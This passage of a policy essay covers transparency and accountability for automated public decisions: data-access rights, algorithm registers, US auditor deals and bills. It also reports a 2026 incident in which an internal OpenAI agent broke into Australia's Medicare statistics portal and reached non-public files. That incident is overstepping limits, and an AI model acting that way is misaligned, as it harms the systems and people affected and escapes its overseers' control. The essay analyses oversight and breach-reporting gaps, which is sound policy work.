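Data protection law may help more. The €2,700 figure is personal data about the claimant, and she can ask for a copy, normally within a month. Once she sees that the office treated three months' wages as one month's income, she has what she needs to appeal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a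 complex formula isn't enough.

These rights work one case at a time and depend on the claimant knowing to use them. They would help the woman correct the refusal of her own claim, but she couldn't use them to find out whether 500 other people had received the same letter.

### Public registers of algorithms

Registers are supposed to give the public that wider view by listing the automated systems that government uses. The Dutch register opened in December 2022. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national bodies about their AI systems and counted 433. Only 5% of them were in the register.

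Britain had a similar problem. The government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that they and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. Both registers have grown since then, but the early figures show that telling departments to register their systems isn't enough, and that an auditor has to count the systems independently to find out how many are missing.

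There is little evidence on how much people use the registers. A journalist may discover a system there and request more documents, but a register entry usually describes a system in general terms and contains no decisions to test. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the model that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. With this access, which a register entry would not have given them, they changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman or struggling with Dutch, among other things, raised a person's score.

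Public statements can also change without readers noticing. An independent Australian tracker keeps copies of government agencies' statements on AI, including Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. The tracker recorded two changes to that statement between November 2025 and May 2026. Like a certificate log, it gives outsiders an earlier version to compare with the current one.

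### Outside auditors and bills in the United States

In the US, the nearest federal equivalent to compulsory audits is a voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

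The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what standards to measure the companies against. The companies also hire the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending them. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under legal rules, and an official body can inspect and punish them. AI auditors would be valuable if they worked under similar rules and oversight, had access to complete logs and had to publish their findings. Without those conditions, the public might learn only that an audit took place.

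Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
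- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

Evaluators inside the companies could see records that outsiders never would, including records of tests on unreleased models, though over time they might become too sympathetic to the people they work beside, a familiar problem in other regulated industries. Liability would give an injured party a reason to investigate and a court the power to order disclosure. But all three proposals concern the developers of the most advanced models, so they would do little for someone whose benefit claim failed because an office gave an ordinary model the wrong income figure.

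### The Medicare breach: a record without notice

An incident in Australia shows that a company can have a record of an event without informing the people affected. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

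Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

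| Period | Length | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had to find the breach in its records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had to tell the agency |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency had to tell the rest of government |

A better log format might have shortened the first of these delays, but not the others. The remedy for the first is to check agents' activity while they are running or soon afterwards. A legal deadline would help with the second. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities. A similar deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the warning by 15 August, 26 days earlier than the email. The third delay was the government's own, and a dedicated contact point for AI incidents could have reduced it.

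The wording of such a duty determines which incidents must be reported. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal to make third parties quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. That could protect many people, but it probably wouldn't have applied here if the agent saw no personal information, whereas a duty to report any unauthorised access by an AI agent would have.

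Once the public knew about the breach, democratic oversight worked fairly well. Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. They showed delays by the government as well as OpenAI. The government also set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. But parliament could ask for the records only because it had learned of the breach, which depended on OpenAI's decision to send the email.

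### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some records private. A full log could reveal how a supplier instructs its agent, and a competitor could copy those instructions. This concern is weaker when a claimant asks to see her own file, because her wages and the benefit rules aren't the supplier's secrets. In most individual disputes, the office could disclose the figures, the rule and the result while the supplier kept its model and much of its software private.

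Where the secret does matter, someone other than its owner should judge the claim to secrecy. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company pleading trade secrets has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the claimant's interest in access. Similarly, when a company under investigation asks the AI Office for the case file, the Office can protect other firms' business secrets but may still disclose what it needs to prove a breach. Such reviews take time, so a claimant with a short appeal deadline would need it suspended.

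Privacy is a stronger reason for limiting access, because benefit files contain details about health, debts and family members. Removing names often isn't enough, since a rare illness and a postcode can identify someone. But different readers need different records. The claimant needs her own file, while a researcher could analyse many files on a secure computer that doesn't allow copying. For the public, error rates and the instructions given to the agent would be more useful than claimants' personal records.

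Security can also justify a delay in telling the public. If OpenAI had published its method of entry on 12 August, other attackers could have used it before Services Australia repaired the portal. A private warning to the agency carried no such risk, so security does not explain why the agency had to wait 29 days for an email.
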